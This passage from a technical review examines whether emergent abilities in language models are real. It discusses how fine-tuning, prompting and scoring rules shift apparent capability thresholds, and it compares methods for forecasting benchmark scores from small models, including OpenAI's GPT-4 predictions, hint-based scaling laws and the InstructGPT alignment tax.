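Here $r$ is the score from guessing, $C$ is pre-training compute, and $c_e$ is the point on the logarithmic compute scale where accuracy starts to rise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ measures how much better newer models do with the same compute. The advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

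The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths examples. The advantage of the newer models disappeared on both benchmarks. Before tuning, every Pythia model had scored at chance on MMLU, so larger Pythia models seemed no better than smaller ones. After tuning, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 followed nearly the same trend.

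The most informative test of emergence used only the older models, which had probably had less practice. The team scored them repeatedly during fine-tuning on the multiple-choice questions.

| | Before tuning | After 64,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at which MMLU scores leave chance | about $10^{22}$ FLOPs | about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs |
| Pythia model of that scale | 6.9 billion parameters | 410 million parameters |
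| Share of variation in accuracy explained by a straight line in log compute | 63% | 95% |

The jump thus moved to models trained with about a seventeenth of the compute, and most of the flat stretch disappeared. The metric was accuracy throughout, so a change of metric can't explain the difference.

#### Letters and knowledge

Much of the MMLU threshold seems to come from the answer format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, performance still rose sharply between $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOPs. When they instead kept accuracy but compared the probabilities of each answer's full text, without listing lettered options, the curve became smoother. The advantage of newer models also vanished, which suggests that those models were better at multiple-choice questions but had no more of the knowledge that MMLU tests.

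They confirmed this on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant advantage when scored on the text of the answers, but gained a large one when they rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format. Memorisation of the test questions would not explain this difference, since the questions stayed the same.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks a model's knowledge of individual facts through pre-training. The model became competent at completing sentences and filling in blanks after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It could not reliably judge whether statements were true until a later stage of pre-training. Testing it only with true-or-false questions would therefore have made this knowledge seem to appear much later than it did.

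GSM8K is different because it has no lettered options, and 600,000 maths examples can teach a model a great deal about solving problems as well as formatting answers. The same fine-tuning worked less well on harder tests. It reduced the advantage of newer models by 19% on MMLU Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question, and by 33% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Cutting MMLU Pro to four options made the remaining difference statistically insignificant, so practice with the wrong number of options may explain part of it. The newer models may also have real advantages that the fine-tuning did not give the older ones.

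In the follow-up paper *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommend giving models the same fine-tuning as a standard part of benchmarking. This adds a lot of computing time, about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors for the original 56 models and their variants. It also changes what a benchmark measures, from what a model does as released to what it can do after fine-tuning.

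### Plots that mix base and tuned models

If fine-tuning moves the threshold, a plot that mixes models with different amounts of fine-tuning can create a jump or hide one. Suppose base models of four increasing sizes score 25%, 25%, 26% and 40%, and their tuned versions score 25%, 33%, 41% and 49%. A plot of the three smallest base models and the largest tuned model would show 25%, 25%, 26% and 49%, a sharper jump than in either family. A plot of the three smallest tuned models and the largest base model would show 25%, 33%, 41% and 40%, so progress would seem to stop at the largest size.

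The metric debate may have this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues described the four models they tested on arithmetic as the "InstructGPT/GPT-3" family. InstructGPT is OpenAI's name for versions of GPT-3 that it trained to follow instructions, so the label covers both tuned and base models and does not show which of the four were tuned. OpenAI sold access to both kinds and did not disclose which of its products corresponded to the models in the GPT-3 paper.

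Sanh and colleagues ran into the same uncertainty with davinci, which OpenAI presented as the base GPT-3 model. They tested it on the inference dataset RTE with the prompt from the GPT-3 paper. It scored 58.8%, compared with the 63.5% reported in the paper. With nine other wordings, its median score was about 53%, close to chance. So even without tuning, someone could have classified the same model as above chance or at chance, depending on the prompt.

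This problem does not affect the main comparison by Schaeffer and colleagues, because both of their curves came from the same outputs. Their claim about scale is less secure, because if OpenAI had tuned only some of the four models, or tuned them differently, the smooth curve under edit distance would combine the effects of size and tuning.

If OpenAI had tuned all four models in the same way, the curve would accurately show how tuned models scale. But the jump that started the debate appeared in base models, and tuning might already have made the four models' arithmetic improve more gradually with size. The experiment would then show how the metric affects tuned models, but not that the metric caused the original jump. A cleaner test would score the base and tuned versions of every size separately under both metrics.

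In other cases too, a model's name doesn't show how it was trained. The 2022 catalogue labels the FLAN results "LaMDA", a name Google also used for a version fine-tuned for dialogue, but Wei, Bosma and colleagues started from a model that had only been pre-trained. The label "base model" doesn't rule out training on instructions either, because some newer base models, including Qwen 1.5, had instruction data in their pre-training.

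### Using fine-tuning to locate the jump

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the moving threshold to build a forecasting method. They took saved checkpoints of the openly available OpenLLaMA models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and plotted their scores against pre-training loss. Their four tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical).

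With ordinary prompts, they found a loss threshold like the one that Du and colleagues had reported. After fine-tuning on a task, the curve had the same shape, but the rise began in weaker models, those with higher loss. Models of different sizes with the same loss again behaved alike. More fine-tuning data moved the turning point further, and Snell and colleagues described its position $E$ after $D$ examples as

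$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the results. To forecast when a model will succeed from a prompt alone, they set $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $k$ is 0.05, $\alpha$ is 1 and $C$ is 1.8. After 50,000 examples, scores start to rise at a loss of 2.34, and after 500 examples at 2.11. Extending the curve down to the five examples in a typical prompt gives 1.88. Someone whose best model has a loss of 2.0 could then predict success at 1.88 before any model had got there.

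They fitted the formula using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which scored at or very close to chance when prompted, and checked it against the larger models. The predicted turning points were off by 0.003 to 0.064 nats. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would work. It succeeded with about a quarter of the necessary compute on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two tasks.

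This improves on extending a flat line, but it is fragile. On CommonsenseQA, removing the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, about ten times the limit of 0.1 nats that Snell and colleagues set for a successful prediction. Even that limit is generous. By their conversion for LLaMA 2, a difference of 0.15 nats separates a 70-billion-parameter model from one with about 325 billion, so an error of 0.1 nats could mean misjudging the required size by a factor of two or more.

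That conversion comes from their work on APPS, a harder set of programming problems. Even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model scored only 0.16% when prompted. After fine-tuning models of three sizes, the team predicted that a prompted model trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The prediction couldn't be checked because no such model existed.

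Snell and colleagues also found the jump on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they measured the log-probability of the correct answer. Their results and those of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the threshold is not just a product of the metric, although it can move considerably without any change in pre-training.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

When light fine-tuning brings out an ability in a small model, it may have revealed an ability the model already had, taught the model the test format, or taught it the task itself. Under each explanation, a different intervention would move the jump.

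| What fine-tuning did | What should be enough to move the jump |
|---|---|
| Revealed an existing ability | A better prompt, with the model's parameters unchanged |
| Taught the format | Training on the same format with unrelated content |
| Taught the task | Training on the content of the task, but not on the format alone |

Snell and colleagues tested on MMLU whether prompting alone could move the turning point. Putting five solved examples in the prompt instead of none hardly moved it. Prefix tuning, which trains a short sequence of numerical inputs to place before the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, hardly moved it either. It improved models that were already past the turning point but did not help weaker ones reach it. These results count against the idea that the weaker models only needed better prompting, but they don't rule it out, because training became unstable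 with more powerful prefixes and the team did not try prompts with hundreds of examples.

Changing the parameters very slightly did move the jump. In low-rank fine-tuning, each adjustment to a table of parameters must follow a simple pattern that far fewer numbers can describe. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, the simplest version trains 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million, yet it moved the jump on MMLU about as far as full fine-tuning did. Such a small change seems unlikely to have added knowledge of 57 subjects, but it could have taught the model to match answers to letters. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up a change that further pre-training would have produced.

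Comparing two fine-tuned copies of a model would best separate the effect of format from that of task. One copy would train on real exam questions and the other on questions with the same layout but no relevant knowledge, such as picking the option that contains a given word. Both would then take the same unseen exam. If they improve equally, the training taught the format, but if only the first improves, the content mattered. Neither Snell and colleagues nor Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran this comparison. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used tuning data from other knowledge tests, which could have taught useful facts along with the format, but their results with full-text answers make format the more likely explanation for much of the shift on MMLU.

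Wei, Bosma and colleagues did run a control of this kind for instruction tuning. They trained the model on the same datasets without instructions, using either just the inputs and outputs or inputs preceded by the dataset's name. Both versions did much worse than FLAN on held-out tasks, so the model had to learn to use instructions, not just train on many tasks.

Training much weaker checkpoints on the same fine-tuning data tests whether the data alone could teach a task. Snell and colleagues effectively did this. On MMLU and GSM8K, the weakest checkpoints stayed near the floor even after training on all the data, so pre-training must have given the stronger checkpoints something that fine-tuning could build on, though not necessarily the finished ability. On CoLA, however, full fine-tuning improved even the weakest checkpoint they tested, which makes it more plausible that the data taught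 the task.

On GSM8K, a model that always gives the most common answer in the training data gets 2.6% of the test questions right. Fine-tuning can teach a model to do this without teaching it any arithmetic, so a rise from zero to 2.6% is not evidence that fine-tuning revealed a hidden ability or created a new one.

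## Can results on small models predict a large model's score?

Snell and colleagues forecast jumps by fine-tuning, but most forecasters use a simpler method. They train a few small models, plot how some measurement changes with compute, and extend the curve to a larger model that nobody has trained yet. These forecasts also test the mirage view against the threshold view. A smooth measurement on small models should show where the score will rise if the jump comes from the scoring rule, but the small models' results may contain no sign of the jump if models change abruptly at some scale.

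The test is imperfect, since a sudden change can still be predictable and a gradual one hard to forecast.

### One step or two

The direct method fits a curve from compute to the score. The two-step method first predicts a smoother quantity, such as the loss on correct answers, then converts it into a score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's Llama 3 as an example of the two-step method. Llama 3's developers fitted the loss on correct answers as a function of compute, then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy.

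The first step works even for models that score at chance, because their loss still falls. The second step requires some models that score above chance, which may have to come from another developer.

Errors in the first step also carry over into the second. Suppose accuracy rises from 30% to 70% as the loss on correct answers falls from 1.2 to 1.0 nats. If the forecast loss is too high by 0.05 nats, the forecast accuracy will be about 10 points too low.

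### Forecasts made in advance

The best-known forecast of a test result concerns GPT-4. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company describes how it predicted the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered the predictions before training ended and used only information from before training began. The team fitted

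$$-\operatorname{mean}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

where $C$ is compute and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. For a single problem, this is the curve that Schaeffer and colleagues used in 2023 to explain sudden jumps in exact match, with compute in place of parameters.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one in the published plot. It was almost as accurate for the other groups, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

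This was a real forecast over a long range, but it predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, not the average pass rate that people usually quote. The two can differ widely. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45%. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 3%, because the rarely solved problem pulls that average down sharply. The report gives no forecast for GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%.

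The fit also covered only problems that every model in it had solved at least once in many attempts. It therefore shows that success can grow predictably from rare to common, but not whether OpenAI could have predicted an ability its small models lacked completely.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize that involves judging whether a bet was wise based on the odds, regardless of the outcome. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

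Hu and colleagues wanted to test OpenAI's claim with a method that others could inspect. They predicted the HumanEval score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters almost exactly by fitting a separate curve to each programming problem. The separate curves gave 5.987%, compared with an actual score of 5.99%, while a single curve for the whole benchmark gave 6.55%. Easy problems can approach a 100% success rate while hard ones are still near zero, and one curve can't describe both. For problems that the small models almost never solved, the team estimated success rates from the loss on a reference solution.

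Some of that precision was luck. On the task of guessing film titles from emoji, separate curves predicted 0.31% and the true figure was 0.26%, an error of 19%, while the single curve was off by only 9%. The extrapolation was also short, since the target model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Training text grew in proportion to model size.

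Marin, an open project for training language models, more recently registered an advance forecast of the final loss of a run with $10^{23}$ FLOPs. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description published with one of Marin's Delphi models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the result and took 300 times less compute than the run. Marin also used a two-step method to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. It had to fit the step from loss to accuracy on other developers' models because its own smaller models all scored at chance, according to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026).

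*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests the two-step method over a shorter range. The researchers fitted their curves to training runs of $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs, then trained a model with eight times the compute of the largest run. The model's loss, log-probability on correct answers and score on CORE, which combines many tests, all landed on the predicted curves. A combined score is easier to forecast than the scores on most single tests, because irregularities in the individual tests partly cancel.

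### Wrong answers can become more likely too

The two-step method has a problem with multiple-choice tests because the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where the link between compute and score weakens. They analysed each question separately for five families of open models on twelve benchmarks.

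The calculation starts with the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct option, out of everything it could write. Exponentiating this gives a probability, and dividing that by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share. The answer counts as right if that share is larger than any other option's.

On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions, compared with only 40% for the correct option's share. The correlations for accuracy were weaker still, and the other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

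The invented example below shows how this happens on one question. For simplicity, only two options have appreciable probability, and the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors on both.

| Model | Probability of correct option | Probability of wrong option | Log-probability of correct option | Correct option's share | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | −3.91 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0 |
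| Medium | 0.05 | 0.06 | −3.00 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Large, case A | 0.08 | 0.07 | −2.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Large, case B | 0.08 | 0.12 | −2.53 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0 |

Between the small and medium models, the correct option becomes two and a half times as likely, but accuracy stays at zero because the wrong option also becomes more likely. Even a perfect forecast of the large model's log-probability on the correct option would not distinguish case A from case B.

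The same pattern appears in real models. The probabilities of the right and wrong options usually rose together as compute increased, but for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

The Brier score changes more smoothly than accuracy but can be nearly as hard to predict from compute, because both depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. This weakens the part of the argument that emergence is a mirage that relied on LaMDA's smooth Brier scores.

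However, Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations on individual questions and did not try to forecast a benchmark score. They argue that shifts among the wrong options don't average out over many questions, because a shift changes accuracy only if it lets one option overtake another. But the share of questions answered correctly can rise steadily even if nobody can predict which questions will change. Forecasting the total score may therefore not require their proposed remedy, a separate forecast for every wrong option on every question.

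### Tasks without a steady trend

On some tasks the total score is irregular too. The 39% success rate that Lourie and colleagues reported came from 46 tasks in an earlier study. Scores followed the expected trend on 18 of those tasks. On the other 28, they fell with scale, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend or rose in a steep S-shape.

The 39% includes only tasks whose scores follow a straight line once the loss has been suitably transformed. A task with an S-shaped rise counted as a failure, although a forecaster using a two-step method could fit an S-shaped curve to it. But that fit would help only after the rise had begun, since many different S-shaped curves look the same along their initial flat part.

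The same task can also show a regular trend in one study and an irregular one in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found different trends on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study but improved cleanly in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, and a clearer trend in the other, where the losses covered a wider range.

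The text used to measure loss also matters. Models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test made up of conversational questions about a passage, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better. A curve from loss to score, or a loss threshold like the one Du and colleagues found, may therefore not transfer to models trained on other data.

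### Fitting scores directly

In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues reported much better results from the direct method. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and scored them on twelve benchmarks. With a fixed ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, they fitted

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is the score, rescaled so that guessing gives zero, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. This is again the curve from the mirage argument, now applied to whole benchmarks. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and a model scores 1%, each tenfold increase in compute takes the score to about 10%, 31%, 56% and 75%.

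The curve was fitted to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs and checked against runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, where its average error was 2.0 percentage points. The relative error in accuracy was 0.6% to 3.7% on ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA, HellaSwag and Winogrande. All six benchmarks were also in the 2024 study of individual questions, so a total score can be predictable even where many individual questions are not. Relative errors were larger on GSM8K (about 10%, or 5.6 points) and on LBPP, a set of programming problems (13%, or 1.5 points).

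Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct method with two versions of the two-step method. The direct method's average relative error was 2.0%, and the two-step versions' were 6.4% and 6.7%. They attribute the larger errors to mistakes accumulating across the two steps. The direct method's average relative error over all twelve benchmarks was 4.7%, so the comparison probably left out some of the harder tests.

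This is good evidence that scores follow a regular curve once they begin to rise. It is much weaker evidence about when the rise begins, because the fit used only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. Krajewski and colleagues note that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. The training data also matter. When they trained models on C4 alone, maths and coding scores stayed at the level of guessing, so there was no curve to fit.

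### Giving small models part of the solution

Van Adrichem and colleagues address the case the direct method leaves out, in which small models score almost zero. They make the test easier by giving each model a hint. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution, and in another, the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model helps choose each token. Scores rise smoothly as the hint grows, even for models that solve almost nothing without help.

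They then fit scores to compute and hint size together. Leaving aside the highest and lowest possible scores, the formula is

$$\log\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = \beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3$$

where $H$ is the size of the hint. Suppose that $\beta_1$ is 2 and $\beta_2$ is 8. A tenfold increase in compute then helps as much as increasing the hint by 0.25. If a model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOPs scores 50% with a hint of 0.75, the forecast is that a model with $10^{23}$ FLOPs will score 50% with no hint.

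One test of the hint method used Marin's Delphi models. On GSM8K, every model trained with less than $10^{22}$ FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the largest, trained with $10^{23}$ FLOPs, scored 25.9%. On an ordinary plot, this looks like a typical case of emergence. Using only models with up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs and help from a stronger model, the hint method predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the same small models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models with up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points.

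This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such jumps can't be predicted from smaller models. It also avoids Wei's objection to substitute metrics, because the forecast predicts ordinary accuracy. But it doesn't show that the ability grew smoothly. The full formula includes a floor, which lets the score stay flat until some amount of compute and then rise, so a forecast with this formula can succeed even if there is a threshold.

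Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested hints on families of post-trained models, using AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very difficult academic questions. With the Delphi results included, the median error with hints was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard curve. The standard curve was easy to improve on here because the tests focused on cases where some models scored zero and others did not. In the worst case, a curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for a larger one that scored 12%.

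The forecasts were made in hindsight and depended on several choices. With Delphi, hiding words in the solution made forecasts much too low over long ranges, and cutting the solution short made them much too high. Averaging the two worked well partly because their errors cancelled. Using a stronger model worked better, but requires a suitable model that divides text into the same tokens. Chance differences between runs also mattered. The average error of this third version was 10.2 points with only one training run at most budgets, and 3.3 points with about three runs at each budget.

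### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Developers also want to know, early in a run, how good the finished model will be. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give the model an expert solution, written by a person or a stronger model. They record how well the model predicts each token, for example whether the token was among its five most likely choices. A model may be able to predict the tokens of a solution well before it can write a solution itself.

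They defined 80 such measurements and, for each test, chose the one that extrapolated best within the early part of training. They then used the first 80,000 training steps of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model to forecast its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. Over ten multiple-choice tests, the average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from ordinary loss and 5.5 for those from compute.

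The new method had the smallest error on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it missed by 6.9 points, while the compute-based forecast was almost exact. Each comparison uses a single final score, so luck affects them all. The comparisons also all come from one run of one model. Patel and colleagues leave open whether the curves hold across model sizes.

Measurements on small models may be more useful for comparing larger models than for predicting their scores. One experiment used tiny models to rank 25 collections of training data by how well a billion-parameter model would do after training on each. The ranking ordered more than 85% of the pairs correctly and took about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute. A developer choosing training data needs only the ranking, which can be right even if every predicted score is wrong.

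*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted formula with a neural network. The network learns how accuracy tends to develop from the training histories of open models, then predicts a new model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. It also worked on families of models outside its training data. It can handle tasks whose scores level off or fall, which a curve that only rises can't describe. But it depends on the new model developing like earlier ones.

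### Tuning the small models

Some forecasts may fail because the small models were badly trained. *Small-Scale Experiments* tests this with models of 4 to 268 million parameters. At each size, the researchers tried different combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they could see no scaling law for loss. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate.

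Small models are much more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If developers tune every size equally little, small models will tend to fall further short of their best performance than large ones. The improvement with scale will then look steeper than it should, which could exaggerate a jump.

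Long extrapolations are risky even with good tuning. The researchers fitted the law several times to independent sets of runs, using models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but separated further out, because each fit gave a different estimate of the loss that no model can eliminate. The researchers therefore recommend small experiments mainly for comparing model designs. In these comparisons, a lower loss means better abilities as long as the training data stay the same. When the data change, the researchers see only a limited ability to predict what large models will do.

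### Which scores can be forecast, and from how far

The forecasts differ in what they predict, how far they extrapolate and whether anyone made them before the result existed.

| Source | What it predicts | Increase in compute | Error | Made in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mean log pass rate on groups of coding problems | at least 1,000× | Small on most groups; no figure given | Yes |
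| Marin | Pre-training loss | 300× | 0.2% | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | HumanEval pass rate | about 2.6× | 0.05% of the score | Yes |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on 12 benchmarks | up to 6.7× | 2.0 points on average | No |
| Patel and colleagues | Scores on 10 multiple-choice tests, within one run | about 18× | 2.4 points on average | No |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K accuracy | 1,000× | under 3 points | No |

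The long-range forecasts made in advance have been of loss and mean log pass rate, which change more regularly than ordinary scores. Coding and maths problems suit long-range forecasts because repeated sampling or hints can reveal slight progress. Multiple-choice scores are predictable over shorter ranges once they rise above the level expected from guessing. Below that level, guessing hides slight progress, and the correct answer's probability is a poor guide to the score because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

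All the successful forecasts across model sizes also relied on models trained in similar ways. Changing the training data or post-training can change the score even if compute stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) accounts for some of this variation by modelling the best performance attainable with a given amount of compute, rather than the average.

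A fit made after the largest model's score is known is weaker evidence than a forecast registered before training, even if the researchers leave that score out of the fit. They can still choose the formula, the benchmarks and how small a run to include after seeing which choices work. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

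## How base and fine-tuned models compare on the same tests

Most of these forecasts extend a curve across models with similar post-training, or with none. To measure how post-training affects a score, researchers test a base model and the post-trained model its developer made from it. Both have the same parameter count and pre-training, so a difference in score must come from post-training or from how the researchers gave the test. These two causes are hard to separate because a prompt that suits one model may not suit the other.

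### Prompts and scoring rules

Base models depend on solved examples in the prompt far more than tuned models do. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports scores with and without such examples. In one test, SST, the model labels 872 snippets of text, such as lines from film reviews, as positive or negative, so guessing gets about 50% right.

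| Model and prompt | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, instruction only | 59% | 62% | 90% |
| GPT-3, with 15 solved examples | 84% | 93% | 94% |
| After RLHF, instruction only | 82% | 82% | 92% |
| After RLHF, with 15 solved examples | 79% | 88% | 94% |

The scores in the first row are not far above chance at two model sizes and then jump to 90%, which looks like a typical emergent ability. The jump disappears if the prompt contains examples, and most of it disappears after RLHF. At 6 billion parameters, RLHF raised the score by 20 points or lowered it by 5, depending on the prompt.

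Giving a base model and its fine-tuned version the same bare instruction shows what users get when they type a request. Claims about emergence are usually about what models can do, and to test that, each model should get the prompt that suits it best. When tested this way, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 was slightly better before RLHF than after it.

The scoring rule matters just as much. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know statistics about the US population. One example question is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.01 and "B" 0.03, they divide each by the total and record a 25% chance of yes. They ignore the other 96% of the probability, which the model put on tokens that don't answer the question. This helps base models, which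 would often have written something other than "A" or "B". If the researchers had let the model in this example write freely and counted only valid answers, it would have failed almost every time.

Scoring by option probabilities therefore tends to shrink the gap between base and tuned models, and scoring generated text tends to widen it. Researchers who score generated text must also decide how to treat answers that a program can't read. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for numerical forecasts in a fixed layout. Claude 3 Haiku, a tuned model, never produced a readable one, so they left it out of the analysis. If they had counted unreadable answers as wrong, it would have scored zero, and a reader might have concluded that it couldn't forecast.

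### What InstructGPT lost

Post-training made some of InstructGPT's scores worse, even with solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and in RTE the model judges whether one passage implies another.

| Test (metric) | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pre-training text mixed in |
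|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

OpenAI's researchers called the losses an "alignment tax", and they worried that it would tempt people to use models that were more capable on such tasks but less aligned. Their remedy was to keep pre-training the model during RLHF. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ written by the model, the training maximises

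$$\operatorname{mean}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\operatorname{mean}\left[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(\text{pre-training text})\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ are the probabilities the model assigns before and during reinforcement learning. The term with $\beta$ penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. The term with $\gamma$ is the ordinary pre-training objective.

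In experiments with the smallest model, a large enough $\gamma$ fully restored performance on SQuAD and DROP, but strengthening the penalty on drift by raising $\beta$ to a hundred times its default value did not. The version released as InstructGPT uses the mixture. The tax therefore came from one recipe, and its size is weak evidence about post-training in general.

Some of the drop in scores may not have been a loss of ability. F1 compares the words in the model's answer with those in the target, and penalises extra words. If the target is "25 to 44" and the model writes a correct ten-word sentence containing it, the answer scores only 0.46. BLEU also rewards matching the wording of a reference translation. A model that has learned to answer the way people like could therefore lose points on both metrics without understanding any less. OpenAI's researchers did not test this explanation,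 and it can't explain the drop on HellaSwag, where the model only chooses between options.

The DROP scores hint that format mattered. Without examples, SFT lowered GPT-3's score from 27.5 to 15.8. With four example passages and their questions in the prompt, the SFT model did slightly better than GPT-3, so it had kept most of the ability it seemed to have lost. After RLHF without pretraining data mixed in, examples recovered only part of the difference.

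Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This preference also depended partly on prompting. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before requests so that GPT-3 would follow them. With the best text they found added to GPT-3's requests, raters preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

#### A test on which only the tuned models improved with size

TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, was one of the eight tasks that Wei and colleagues used as their main evidence for emergence. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT the same prompt, with six solved examples, and used specially trained models to judge whether the answers were both true and informative.

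| | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19% | 19% | 25% |
| InstructGPT | 29% | 46% | 69% |

Truthfulness scores rise steadily with size in the tuned models but hardly at all in the base models, even though both had the same pre-training. Size made the models much better at learning truthfulness from post-training, but testing the base models with this prompt could not have shown that.

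OpenAI saw a similar pattern with GPT-4 the following year. The base model was only slightly better at TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI hadn't checked whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of this gain could have come from training on them.

### GPT-4's exam scores

RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average score on exams. OpenAI gave the base model and the RLHF model the multiple-choice parts of 28 exam papers. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability to pass exams came mainly from pre-training.

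The protocol was reasonably fair to the base model because the prompt contained solved questions with explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. OpenAI did not compare the models on the written-answer sections because its method of collecting those answers favored models that follow instructions.

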